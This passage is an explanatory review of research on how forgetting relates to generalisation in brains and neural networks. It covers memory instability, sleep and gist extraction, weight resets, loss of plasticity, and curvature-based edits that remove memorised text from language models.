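The loss of detail may also accompany generalisation without causing it. *Memory instability as a gateway to generalization* (Robertson, 2018) proposes that new memories are unstable for several hours and can interact during that time. The interaction strengthens what the memories have in common, so someone who learns tennis and badminton in quick succession may pick up skills that also help with squash. The interaction also damages details specific to each memory, but only as a side effect.

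In experiments that Robertson describes, learning a sequence of actions helped people learn a sequence of words with the same underlying structure, as long as the memory of the actions was still unstable. The more of the action sequence they forgot, the more it helped them learn the words. When the researchers stabilised the first memory, the benefit disappeared. Robertson accepts that forgetting may drive generalisation in some cases. But where his explanation is right, the benefit comes from comparing the memories, so deleting details would not reproduce it.

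### A simulated forager

Simulations avoid some of these problems, because a researcher can change how much a program forgets and nothing else. Yalnizyan-Carson and Richards simulated an agent searching for a reward in four mazes, each a 20-by-20 grid of squares. For each square it had visited, the agent stored how well each of the four possible moves had turned out. On each later visit, it looked up the stored square most similar to its current one and favoured the moves that had worked best there. When its memory was full, it overwrote the entry it had gone longest without updating.

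The agent generally did best when its memory could hold only 60–70% of the maze's squares, though the improvement over a full memory was modest. When its memory could hold only 25%, it did worse than with a full memory in every maze except the one without walls. The reward never moved, so the improvement did not come from forgetting an outdated location. The agent's oldest entries tended to describe squares it rarely visited, and often recorded chance moves from one wandering route. Without such an entry, the agent used the entry for a nearby square, which made its choices in neighbouring squares more consistent and its paths to the reward shorter.

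This benefit required two conditions. First, nearby squares had to have similar codes in the agent's memory, so that it could use what it remembered about one square to fill in for a forgotten neighbour. When the codes were unrelated, any forgetting made the agent worse, and at 25% capacity it did little better than an agent moving at random. Second, the agent had to forget its oldest entries. When Yalnizyan-Carson and Richards deleted entries at random instead, the benefit disappeared, because the agent lost more memories of the squares near the reward and in the gaps between rooms, which many routes depend on.

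### Predictive forgetting

In *Why the Brain Consolidates*, Fountas, Oomerjee and colleagues (2026) turn the overfitting argument into a mathematical theory of predictive forgetting. This means keeping the parts of an experience that help to predict an outcome and discarding the rest. Someone learning to tell cats from dogs might at first store everything about a photograph of a cat, including the lamp behind it. Predictive forgetting would discard the lamp and keep the shape of the ears, which will help with the next photograph.

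The theory rests on a limit to the generalisation gap:

Δ ≤ Õ( √( (I(X;Z|Y) + C) / n ) )

Δ is the gap, and n is the number of training examples. X is the input (the photograph), Y is the outcome to predict ("cat" or "dog"), and Z is the code that the learner stores for X. I(X;Z|Y) is the information that Z still provides about X once Y is known. The encoder is the part of the system that turns X into Z, and C measures how much information it contains about its particular training examples. Õ means the formula leaves out constants and slowly growing logarithmic factors.

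Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and each photograph has one of eight equally common backgrounds, unrelated to the animal. A code that records both the animal and the background holds four bits, one for the animal and three for the background. Once the animal is known, three bits remain, so I(X;Z|Y) is 3. A code that records only the animal lowers this to 0 and predicts the label just as well. To halve the limit, a learner must cut I(X;Z|Y) + C to a quarter, or train on four times as many examples.

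The formula comes from *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2023). An earlier conjecture had no term like C, and other researchers found a counterexample to it. An encoder could memorise the label of every training photograph and output only that label. Its code would hold a single bit, with almost no surplus detail, but the system would fail on new photographs. Kawaguchi and colleagues proved a limit that also counts what the encoder has memorised. They conclude that compressing the code is one way to control generalisation error, but not a necessary one.

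The formula also gives only an upper bound on the gap. The actual gap may already be far smaller, so lowering the bound might change nothing. The formula applies only to new data from the same source as the training data, so it offers no protection against shortcuts. If every training photograph of a duck shows water and no other training photograph does, the label already determines whether there is water. Recording the water then adds nothing to I(X;Z|Y), so predictive forgetting creates no pressure to remove it.

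### Compressing after learning

Training methods can already push a network towards compact codes while it learns. Fountas and colleagues argue that compressing the codes afterwards can work better, for three reasons. First, a learner often cannot predict which details will matter. If it has to record an experience faithfully, its code must keep nearly everything in the input, including details irrelevant to the outcome. In the example above, a code that can reproduce the photograph must keep the three bits of background. Second, refining stored codes leaves the encoder unchanged, so it can keep recording new experiences in full. Third, a system that learns from the compressed codes cannot memorise details they no longer contain.

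The first reason is strongest when one code has to hold both the details and a summary, because a system with two stores could keep them separately. Fountas and colleagues suggest that the brain does something like this, with the neocortex, its outer layer, holding the summary while the hippocampus may keep the details. Their theory therefore doesn't directly explain why mice forget when new neurons form in the hippocampus.

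The researchers first tested the theory on image classifiers, using five standard datasets. An encoder turned each image into a code, and the researchers then froze the encoder. A second network, the refiner, adjusted the code over several steps without seeing the image again, and a third network, the readout, predicted the label. More refinement steps raised accuracy on new images and narrowed the generalisation gap. On the dataset of handwritten digits, the researchers tried to get the same result with stronger measures against overfitting during training. These also narrowed the gap but, unlike refinement, reduced accuracy.

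It is less clear that forgetting caused the improvement. The refiner was trained mainly to make the readout's answers correct, using labelled images that the readout had not trained on. Its training formula has no term that directly rewards discarding information. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the extra training.

The measurements of information are also only proxies. Fountas and colleagues estimated how much the codes revealed about the images from how widely the codes spread out, and this estimate fell. They estimated how much the codes revealed about the labels from the readout's error rate, and this estimate rose. But the true amount of information about the labels cannot have risen, because the refiner worked only from the existing code, and processing a code cannot add information to it. A better explanation is that refinement made the information easier for the readout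 to use.

In another experiment, the network turned each stored code back into an image, then encoded that image again under a stronger penalty for large values. Codes with fewer than 64 numbers per image had little room for irrelevant detail, and this replay made little difference. With 256 or more, a readout trained on the original codes overfitted badly, while one trained on the replayed codes overfitted much less and did better on new images.

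The largest test used Llama-3-8B, a language model from 2024. Such models store keys and values for each piece of text they process, and use them to find and retrieve earlier material. Fountas and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on mathematics problems, then froze it and trained a refiner to rewrite these stored entries. During the refiner's training, the model's errors in predicting the text of the training problems stayed about the same, while its errors on new problems fell almost to the same level. The refiner changed the values considerably but barely altered the keys.

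This is encouraging, but the researchers measured how well the model predicted text, not how many problems it solved. They also measured how far the stored entries moved, but an entry can change a lot without losing detail. The entries are temporary notes on the current text, so rewriting them removes nothing from the model's weights.

### People who forget unusually little

If forgetting helps people generalise, those who forget very little should generalise badly. Richards and Frankland cite Patient S., whom the Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria described in a book published in English in 1968. S. could forget something only by willing himself to. By Luria's account, he remembered events in great detail but could not generalise across them. But S. also had strong synaesthesia, in which sounds set off colours and other sensations. This may have made abstract thinking harder for him,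 and a single case cannot show whether his memory or his synaesthesia was responsible.

People with highly superior autobiographical memory, who can recall details from nearly every day of many years of their lives, are a better comparison. In *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*, LePort, Stark and colleagues (2016) asked them and a control group about events from one week, one month, one year and ten years before. Both groups recalled the same number of events from a week earlier, but those with exceptional memories recalled more of the older ones. They seem to take in about as much as other people but forget less of it, rather like the flies with blocked Rac1.

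People with highly superior autobiographical memory are an unusually good natural test of whether people need to forget, but the test has to measure generalisation, and LePort and colleagues measured recall. Reports that the ability is a burden do not settle the matter either, because someone can find their memories exhausting and still make good predictions. The review *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* describes a woman known as AJ, who called her remembering "non-stop, uncontrollable and totally exhausting". LePort and colleagues also found a link between how consistently these people recalled events and their obsessive-compulsive tendencies. The ability also covers only memories of a person's own life, so it may not affect other kinds of learning.

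In *Exploring Inhibitory Control Processes in Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, Talbot, Gatti and colleagues (2025) write that people with HSAM are not continually flooded by memories, and hypothesise that an unusually strong ability to inhibit unwanted memories protects them. If that is right, a person can avoid interference from details by suppressing them rather than losing them.

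### Sleep and the gist of experience

Fountas and colleagues predict that sleep speeds up the compression of memories, because the brain is then free to rework them without new input. One common test uses lists of related words, such as "bed", "dream", "night" and "rest". People often also remember "sleep", although it was not on the list, which suggests they have stored the gist. A meta-analysis of such studies, *When does sleep affect veridical and false memory consolidation?* (Newbury and Monaghan, 2018), found that sleep had no overall effect on accurate or false memories, but its effect varied with list length and was greater when people had to recall the words than when they only had to recognise them.

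A false memory of "sleep" might reflect what people already know about the words. Using abstract shapes reduces this problem. Lutz, Diekelmann and colleagues (2017), in *Sleep Supports the Slow Abstraction of Gist from Visual Perceptual Memories*, showed people sets of shapes, each derived from an unseen prototype. Ten hours later, those who had slept remembered individual shapes better but were no better at recognising the prototypes. After a year, only those who had slept soon after learning showed significant knowledge of the gist.

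A similar experiment by the same group did not find this effect. Lutz, Himbert and colleagues (2025), in *Long‐Term Visual Gist Abstraction Independent of Post‐Encoding Sleep*, tested 16 people after 20 minutes and after a week, and 12 of them again after about a year. Participants often recognised the unseen prototypes at every stage, but whether they had slept or stayed awake in the first 12 hours after learning made no difference. The researchers attribute the different result to a task that made memories of the prototypes and of individual shapes less distinct. They may be right, but such a small study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

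In *No evidence for a preferential role of sleep in episodic memory abstraction*, Talamini, van Moorselaar and colleagues (2022) report two further experiments in which sleep had no special role in drawing general knowledge from separate experiences. Their earlier work had found that people do this both awake and asleep. In *Mechanisms contributing to sleep-dependent memory generalization*, Lerner, Pilly and Moustafa (2022) consider sleep important for generalisation but acknowledge extensive debate about the size of its effects.

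None of this rules out predictive forgetting, which could also happen while people are awake. But if people recognise a prototype 20 minutes after seeing the shapes, as the 2025 result suggests, they have probably extracted the gist before forgetting most of the detail. Later forgetting may make the gist more prominent without having produced it. The test can also affect the result. *Examining memory specificity and generalization contributions to false recall in DRM paradigm* describes experiments in which people developed false memories only after a test had prompted them to connect separate experiences.

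### Learners that do not need to forget

Some learners can adapt without forgetting, at least as *Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines the term. Under this definition, a learner forgets if training on data generated from its own predictions changes those predictions on average. Such data contain nothing new, so a change on average means that the learner has lost something.

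Sanati and colleagues prove that an exact Bayesian learner passes this test. Such a learner assigns probabilities to all the possibilities it considers and updates them by the rules of probability. Suppose it starts by treating every possible payout rate for the gambler's machine as equally likely. After 20 wins, it gives another win a probability of 21/22. A further win would raise this to 22/23, and a loss would lower it to 21/23. Weighted by how likely the learner thinks each result is, the average is

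(21/22) · (22/23) + (1/22) · (21/23) = 21/22

which is where it started.

This learner adapts as slowly as the plain average, taking 20 losses to come down to one half, because it assumes that the payout rate never changes. A Bayesian learner that allowed for sudden changes would lower its estimate much faster, because the losses would soon raise the probability it assigned to a change. It would not have to discard any evidence, but it would need a good model of how the world changes. Multiplying old evidence by 0.9 is a simple substitute for such a model.

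Exact Bayesian calculations are impractical for large neural networks. Networks trained by gradient descent do forget in this sense, even when their data come from a single unchanging source. In several of Sanati and colleagues' experiments, training was most efficient at an intermediate level of forgetting. They measured efficiency by how quickly the loss fell on the training data, which does not measure generalisation. They also varied forgetting indirectly, for example by changing the network's size or how strongly earlier updates carried over into later ones. These changes affect training in many ways, so forgetting may not have caused the difference in efficiency.

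A network may also be able to keep the details and learn the general rule. In *One system for learning and remembering episodes and rules*, Hewson, Sloman and Dubova (2024) trained small networks on ten examples. Each answer combined a general rule with a random part specific to that example, so a network had to memorise the random parts to do well in training. The networks ranged from half the size needed to memorise everything to 100 times that size. Those with ten or 100 times the needed size were better than the smaller ones both at memorising the examples and at applying the rule to new ones. They also retained more of the original answers and the rule after learning new answers to the same ten inputs.

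The task was tiny, but the result challenges the idea that storing detail must harm generalisation. Some theorists even argue that memorising rare examples can improve accuracy on rare cases. In experiments by Fountas and colleagues, larger codes led to more overfitting and made replay more useful, which is almost the opposite of what Hewson and colleagues found. The tasks and the kinds of capacity differ too much to say which result is more typical. The two studies also partly measured different things. A generalisation gap can widen while accuracy on new data improves, if accuracy on the training data improves faster. A model that guesses at random has almost no gap, so a narrower gap is worth having only if accuracy on new data does not fall.

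## Resetting part of a network and retraining it

Researchers can make a trained network forget by overwriting some of its weights with random numbers. They can then train it again on the same data and check whether it does better on new examples. Zhou, Vani and colleagues (2022), in *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, call this approach forget-and-relearn. It has four steps:

1. Train the network.
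2. Make it forget part of what it learned, usually by reinitialising some weights, which means giving them random values like those they had before training.
3. Train it again on the same data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Each round of training is a "generation".

Step 2 counts as forgetting only if the network's accuracy on its training data falls, since otherwise it would have nothing to relearn. The network must also keep some information about that data, or each generation would start from scratch. In practice, training accuracy right after the reset should be lower than before but better than chance. For example, if a network sorts images into 100 equally common classes and got 99% of its training images right before the reset, it should score below 99% but above 1% afterwards.

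Zhou and colleagues hypothesise that retraining strengthens the features that stay useful after every reset. A good reset therefore removes more of what the researcher wants to lose than of what they want to keep. When the problem is overfitting, the researcher mostly wants to lose memorised examples, and even random resets seem to damage these most. Zhou and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, a tenth of which had random labels. Even after the network matched every training label, reinitialising random weights in a copy reduced accuracy more on the mislabelled images than on the others. They also tested a larger network trained on ImageNet, a big collection of photographs, looking only at training images it classified correctly. Reinitialising a random 20% of the weights cut accuracy to 18% on the tenth of these images that were hardest for the network, and to 46% on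 the rest.

### Resetting the later layers

An earlier method, knowledge evolution, divides the weights into two groups before training starts. After each round of training, called a generation, it keeps the first group and reinitialises the second. Ahmed Taha and colleagues introduced it in 2021 and reported that it improved generalisation. But the division takes no account of what the weights will learn.

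Zhou and colleagues wanted a more selective reset. Other researchers had found that a network tends to reach its answers to easy examples in its early layers and its answers to difficult ones only in its later layers. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept the early layers and reinitialised every layer after a certain depth, a method they call later-layer forgetting.

They tested it on small datasets, where overfitting is a serious problem. The Flower dataset has 102 kinds of flower and only ten training images of each. An 18-layer network trained for 200 passes through these images classified 51.0% of new images correctly. After ten more generations with later-layer forgetting, it reached 70.9%. Ordinary training for the same total number of passes reached 66.9%, and knowledge evolution 63.3%. So about 16 of the 20 percentage points gained came from longer training, and about four from the resets.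 All these networks were trained with label smoothing, which discourages overconfidence by setting the target probability for the correct label slightly below 100%.

The results on four other datasets were similar:

| Dataset | Training images per class (approximate) | Ordinary training of equal length | Knowledge evolution | Later-layer forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 10 | 66.9% | 63.3% | 70.9% |
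| Birds | 30 | 70.5% | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| Aircraft | 33 | 65.3% | 63.3% | 70.8% |
| Indoor scenes | 80 | 61.3% | 59.6% | 64.4% |
| Dogs | 100 | 66.2% | 63.9% | 68.5% |

The two conditions may explain why knowledge evolution did worse than ordinary training. On the Flower dataset, after the first few generations, the network still got nearly 100% of its training images right immediately after each reset, so the resets were no longer causing forgetting.

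Later-layer forgetting did not help on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images. With one network it scored 95.9% on CIFAR-10 and 81.0% on CIFAR-100, against 96.3% and 81.3% for ordinary training of equal length. With a second network the two methods were about equal. These datasets have more images per class, which reduces the pressure to memorise, but that can't be the whole explanation. CIFAR-100 has 500 images per class, the same as Tiny ImageNet, where ten generations of later-layer forgetting reached 56.9%, compared with 54.4% for a single generation and 49.3% for ordinary training of equal length.

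### Why retraining helps

If later-layer forgetting works by removing the right information, resetting the early layers instead should reduce accuracy. On the Flower dataset, early-layer resets gave lower accuracy than both later-layer forgetting and ordinary training. The comparison is imperfect because the early layers hold far fewer weights, so resetting them replaced 6% or 25% of the weights, compared with 75% for later-layer forgetting.

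Zhou and colleagues also asked which layers improve during retraining. They tested whether the later layers benefit from restarting on top of well-developed early layers by freezing the early layers after the first generation and continuing to reset and retrain the later ones. Accuracy did not improve significantly.

In the reverse experiment, they gave the later layers new random values in each generation, froze all of them except the output layer, and trained the early layers. Accuracy still rose substantially, but it rose much less when the frozen layers had the same random values in every generation. The early layers therefore seem to improve because they have to work with a series of different later layers. A feature that helps only in combination with particular later weights becomes useless when those weights change.

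This suggests that the benefit comes at least partly from varied training conditions, and losing memorised examples may be only one way to vary them. Zhou and colleagues hope researchers can eventually get the same benefit with less repeated training.

They found a similar pattern in iterated learning, an idea from research on how human languages evolve. In the version for neural networks, a "sender" network describes a coloured shape in a short message, and a "receiver" network uses the message to pick out the right object. After the two have learned to do this together, a new sender trains briefly on the old sender's messages and replaces it. This brief training is the forgetting step, because the new sender learns only the parts of the language it can pick up quickly.

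Over many generations, the languages become more compositional, with one symbol for the colour and another for the shape. A sender can then describe a blue star even if it has never seen one. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the improvement came after the imitation stage, when the new sender practised with the receiver. This differs from the usual explanation, which is that the parts of a language that follow a rule are easier to imitate. They also found that partially resetting both networks worked better than resetting only the receiver.

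### Resets and well-tuned training

Resets have to compete with other ways to reduce overfitting. Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Re-initialization Work?*, trained more than 15,000 image classifiers to compare them, giving every method roughly the same amount of computation. They focused on a method called Shrink and Perturb, which partly resets every weight:

new weight = 0.4 × trained weight + 0.1 × random starting weight

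On CIFAR-10, with no other protection against overfitting, Shrink and Perturb raised accuracy from 83.8% to 88.8%. But ordinary training reached 95.0% when the researchers added and carefully tuned weight decay, random alterations to the training images and a gradually falling learning rate. Adding Shrink and Perturb to these three measures gave 94.7%. On ImageNet, with the same measures, it reduced accuracy from 70.8% to 69.7%. The benefits may overlap partly because Shrink and Perturb and weight decay both keep the weights small.

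Resets remained useful when many of the training labels were wrong. Zaidi and colleagues gave random labels to 40% of the training images in Tiny ImageNet. With all the usual measures in place, Shrink and Perturb improved accuracy on new images by more than 15 points. This version also trained the network to match its own predictions from before each reset, which accounts for some of the gain.

Networks tend to learn correctly labelled examples before mislabelled ones. Zaidi and colleagues suspect that each reset interrupts training before the network becomes confident about the wrong labels. Simply training for less time did not help as much.

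### Over-reliance on early experience

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, guided by rewards. Its behaviour determines what it experiences next, so bad early habits can reduce the quality of its later data. Many agents also store their experiences in a "replay buffer" and train on them repeatedly. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found that an agent can overfit to its first experiences and then fail to learn from later ones.

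In an extreme test, Nikishin and colleagues had an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points and update its networks on them 100,000 times. The agent then returned to normal training, but had not recovered after almost a million new steps. In a second experiment, an agent performed badly because it trained too often on each experience. A newly initialised agent learned quickly when given the first one's replay buffer, so the stored experiences were good enough, but the overfitted network could no longer learn from them.

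Nikishin and colleagues' remedy was to periodically reinitialise the last few layers, or the whole of a small network, and keep the replay buffer. This raised the average score by 26% across 26 Atari video games, and by 31% and 34% for two other agents on simulated control tasks. These averages leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. Performance dropped after each reset, but recovered within a few thousand steps in the tasks they examined closely. When they emptied the buffer too, performance suffered badly, because the agent needed the stored experience to relearn and improve its behaviour.

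### Networks that stop learning

Long training can also make a network worse at learning anything new. Researchers call this loss of plasticity and distinguish it from catastrophic forgetting. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) by training a network to tell apart two ImageNet classes, such as cats and houses, then two others, and so on through thousands of pairs. The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early pairs. By the 2,000th pair, it did little better than a simple linear model, or worse with some settings.

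In related experiments, many units had become dormant, which means that they were almost never active. Dohare and colleagues developed a training method, continual backpropagation, that finds and replaces units that contribute little. It scores each unit by a running average of

|output of the unit| × Σ |outgoing weights|

A unit with a low score has little effect on the next layer. Every so often, the method gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement does not disturb what the network already does. The method does not replace new units for a while, which gives them time to become useful. In one experiment, it replaced about one unit every 200 steps in a layer of 512.

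That experiment used CIFAR-100 and introduced five classes at a time. By the end, a conventionally trained network was 5% less accurate than one retrained from scratch, and continual backpropagation removed this deficit. It also helped a simulated ant keep adapting its walk as the researchers changed the floor's friction. Weight decay reduced the loss of plasticity in many cases. According to *AltNet* (2025), the precise cause of this loss is still unknown.

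Continual backpropagation hardly counts as forgetting under Zhou and colleagues' definition, because it resets units that store almost nothing useful. Its success shows that a network can benefit from resetting such units, but it is much weaker evidence that losing knowledge helps.

### Resetting word embeddings

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. One way to adapt an English model to another language is to replace its embeddings with newly trained ones and leave the rest of the network (the "body") unchanged. This works well with plenty of text, but performance drops sharply with fewer than about 10 million tokens.

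In *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting*, Chen, Marchisio and colleagues (2023) tried to prepare a model for this change. They trained a small English model for 125,000 steps and reinitialised its embeddings every 1,000 steps, while the body trained as usual. They then adapted this model and an ordinary one to 14 languages, using only 5 million tokens of each.

The main test was to classify whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, so guessing would score about 33%. The model with resets averaged 62.7%, compared with 53.3% for the ordinary model. It also learned faster, reaching 57.8% after 5,000 steps of adaptation, when the ordinary model was still close to chance. The benefit was greatest for languages unlike English, such as Thai, where accuracy rose from 35.3% to 59.7%. But the model with resets did slightly worse in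 English (85.1% against 86.1%) and Vietnamese (62.8% against 65.8%).

Chen and colleagues think the resets forced the body to learn general knowledge that did not depend on particular embeddings. This resembles Zhou and colleagues' finding that early layers improve when the later ones keep changing. But the resets also gave the model practice at what the test required, since adaptation began by replacing the embeddings. A model trained this way will not necessarily learn other things faster, such as new facts in English.

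### Resets in large language models

Later experiments have tested whether language models lose plasticity as they grow, and whether resets help with fine-tuning, which means further training a model that has already learned from a large body of text.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models on repeated cycles of eight languages, with 5 billion tokens per language in each cycle. After each cycle, they measured how efficiently a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight. The models had between 5 million and 314 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly weights), excluding embeddings. Training on the other languages helped most models learn Vietnamese at first, but every model eventually became worse at it. The decline began after the first cycle in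 the smallest model, but only after the seventh in a model with 83 million parameters.

The researchers fitted a formula for when the decline starts:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

A model with ten times as many parameters outside the embeddings would train for about 6.7 times as long before it began to lose plasticity. With a billion such parameters, the decline would start after about 360 turns of 5 billion tokens each, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This prediction is for a model much larger than those tested, but it roughly agrees with earlier work in which billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens. The three smallest models tested also lost plasticity when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues list several kinds of reset as possible remedies but did not test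 them.

Reinitialising much of a large language model would destroy knowledge that was very expensive to train. For fine-tuning, researchers have instead moved weights back towards their values in an earlier version of the model:

new weight = α × current weight + (1 − α) × earlier weight

Setting α to 1 leaves the model unchanged, and setting it to 0 restores the earlier version.

In *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this method while training models on pairs of better and worse answers. They first showed that language models can over-rely on early examples, much as Nikishin and colleagues' agents did. A model that trained 200 times on one small batch never caught up in mathematics, even after training on all the remaining data.

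Reset Replay trains on each batch several times and moves some of the weights halfway back to their earlier values before each repeat. A Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters averaged 25.6% on six mathematics tests before this training. It reached 27.2% after three rounds of a standard preference-training method, and 28.4% with Reset Replay. With four other training methods, Reset Replay added 0.2 to 3.1 points over three ordinary rounds.

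Reset Replay also changes the mix of training data and the loss, so the resets account for only part of the improvement. With these other changes but no reset (α = 1), the model scored 41.7% on a test of school mathematics and 36.1% on a harder one. With α at 0.5, it scored 43.0% and 37.9%. This gain came from resetting one set of weights in each layer. Resetting all of them lowered the score on the easier test to 37.8%, almost the same as before training.

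*When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that first learn to imitate worked answers and then improve through reinforcement learning. It finds that too much imitation makes the second stage less effective. One copy of a 4-billion-parameter model was given two passes through the worked answers, and another was given 32. Before reinforcement learning, the 32-pass copy had a slightly higher average score across mathematics and other subjects (10.0 against 9.1). Afterwards its score was lower (14.9 against 17.0). The extra passes had led it to put almost all the probability on one next token at each step, so it had fewer alternatives to try during reinforcement learning.

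To repair the over-trained copy, Liu, Liu and colleagues averaged its weights with those of the original model. They then found the neurons that contributed most to its overconfident predictions and restored their original values. These two steps cut the score from 10.0 to 5.4, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 17.5. With averaging alone, the score after reinforcement learning was 17.0, so averaging accounted for most of the improvement.

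The repair was only slightly better than stopping after two passes. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model that used software tools, the two scored almost the same (53.9 against 53.8). The repair is still useful when developers do not know in advance how much imitation is best, since finding out may require several expensive runs. It also raised the overall score of the copy with only two passes from 17.0 to 17.6. That copy's scores fell from 20.0 to 18.9 in mathematics, the subject of its training, but rose from 14.1 to 16.3 in other subjects.

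Resets can help language models with fine-tuning and later reinforcement learning, but the gains are mostly modest. These experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much the largest models would benefit.

### What resets keep

Resetting weights takes almost no compute, but retraining can take a lot. On the Flower dataset, the original training took 200 passes, and the ten added generations took another 2,000. Zaidi and colleagues avoided this extra compute by dividing a fixed amount of training into stages, but the network then had less time after each reset to recover what had been removed. Retraining also requires suitable data, which a developer may no longer have or be allowed to use.

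Zhou and colleagues describe a "Goldilocks zone" for how much to forget. If the reset is too small, the network may return to almost the same solution, and if it is too large, the network cannot build on earlier generations. Even a reset of the right size does not ensure that the network keeps the right things, because an ordinary reset has no forget set specifying what to remove, and retraining brings back whatever the network learns easily and consistently from the data.

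Resetting part of a network works well against random labelling errors, which are hard to learn because they follow no pattern. Unusual but correct examples can also be hard to learn, so a reset may remove them along with the errors. Zhou and colleagues rely on retraining to recover the correct examples.

Unwanted patterns can also be easy to learn. A network that relies on water to recognise ducks can relearn that shortcut after each reset, and repeated resets might even strengthen it, because water remains a useful cue. The agent that heads right instead of towards the coin can also relearn this behaviour, unless a developer varies the coin's position in training or targets the behaviour directly.

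## Removing memorised examples

After a reset, a network forgets memorised examples more than others, but it can also forget unusual examples that it had learned correctly. More targeted methods are designed to find what a network has memorised and remove only that.

### Measuring memorisation

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) introduced the memorisation score, which compares networks trained with and without a particular example, such as the cat picture labelled "chair". Measuring it directly would take many training runs for every example. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) estimated the scores for all ImageNet images from the same 2,000 networks, each trained on a random 70% of the images. For any given image, about 1,400 networks had trained on it and about 600 had not, so comparing the two groups gave an estimate of its score.

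About 32% of ImageNet's training images scored 0.3 or more. The highest scorers were a mixture of mislabelled, ambiguous and merely unusual pictures.

Feldman showed that the average memorisation score across a training set equals the expected generalisation gap. A network that gets every training image right but only 76% of new ones has an average score of about 0.24. Removing all its memorisation would close the gap, but might do so only by lowering training accuracy to 76%.

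The score also indicates that most memorisation occurs before a network's last layer. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only that layer on parts of CIFAR-100, 38 images scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. Replacing the last layer alone would therefore not remove most of the memorisation.

For language models, researchers often use a simpler test, in which they give the model the start of a passage from its training data and check whether it reproduces the rest word for word. Unlike Feldman's score, this test doesn't show whether the model could have produced the same text without training on the passage. This limitation matters most for formulaic text.

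### Editing weights by curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to remove memorised text without a forget set. Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move in a given direction. The loss on a memorised example rises steeply when the weights move in certain directions, but these directions differ between examples.

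Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single memorised example and zero for 999 others, while another has a curvature of 1 for all 1,000. The averages are 0.1 and 1. Directions that many examples share therefore have a much higher average curvature over a lot of data than directions used for single examples, which look nearly flat.

Calculating the full curvature of a large model is impractical, so Merullo and colleagues approximated it for one weight matrix at a time. They measured how the inputs to the matrix vary together, and how the gradients at its output do. This gave them a set of input directions v and output directions u, which they used to rewrite the matrix W as a sum of components:

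W = Σ cᵢⱼ · uᵢvⱼᵀ

Here cᵢⱼ is the amount of each component in the matrix. The estimated curvature of a component is λᵢμⱼ, where λᵢ measures how much the gradients vary along uᵢ and μⱼ measures how much the inputs vary along vⱼ. The edit keeps enough of the highest-curvature components to make up a chosen share of the total curvature and sets the rest to zero. In OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, Merullo and colleagues edited three late layers and kept 60% of the total curvature.

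They compared this edit with BalancedSubnet, which uses a forget set to learn which weights to switch off, and with a simpler edit that drops a matrix's smallest components without using curvature. The first test used training passages that the model could continue exactly for 48 tokens. The second used famous historical quotations, which were not used to tune any of the methods.

| Measure | Original model | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet | Dropping the smallest components |
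|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recalled exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| Quotations recalled exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% | 17.5% |
| Perplexity on ordinary text (lower is better) | 19.0 | 22.8 | 23.6 | 22.5 |

The curvature edit's big advantage over BalancedSubnet was on the quotations, because it did not depend on examples of what to forget. However, the simpler edit did almost as well in this model, so these results alone do not show that curvature is essential. In a smaller, 1-billion-parameter model, the curvature edit did better on the quotations (27.7% against 39.6%).

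The damage to other skills was uneven. The edited 7B model kept 95–106% of its original scores on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions that came with a source text. It kept only 74–86% on questions that required facts from memory, and 66–74% on arithmetic. In one problem about flocks of 20, 80 and 160 sheep, it reasoned exactly as the original model had, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

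Recall of uncommon facts fell most. Accuracy at naming a country's largest city barely changed, while accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%. Merullo and colleagues do not know whether the model had memorised its arithmetic or used precise mechanisms that few other tasks need. In either case, a component with low average curvature can be useful even though few examples use it.

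Curvature can also be a poor guide to individual examples. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a related measure helped show when an image generator had begun to memorise, but not how many copies of a particular image it had trained on.

Generalisation improved most clearly in an image classifier that Merullo and colleagues trained on ImageNet after giving 10% of the images random labels. The edit cut the share of these images given their memorised wrong label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share given their true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. A network trained without the random labels reached 77.2%, so the edit recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy.

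Low verbatim recall does not prove that memorised text has been removed. Merullo and colleagues expect that further training could bring it back. *AI Engram* (2026) reports a different one-step edit that reduced exact recall on the TOFU benchmark more than the methods it was compared with, but NPO and similar methods scored better on privacy and overall.

### Setting memorised text aside during training

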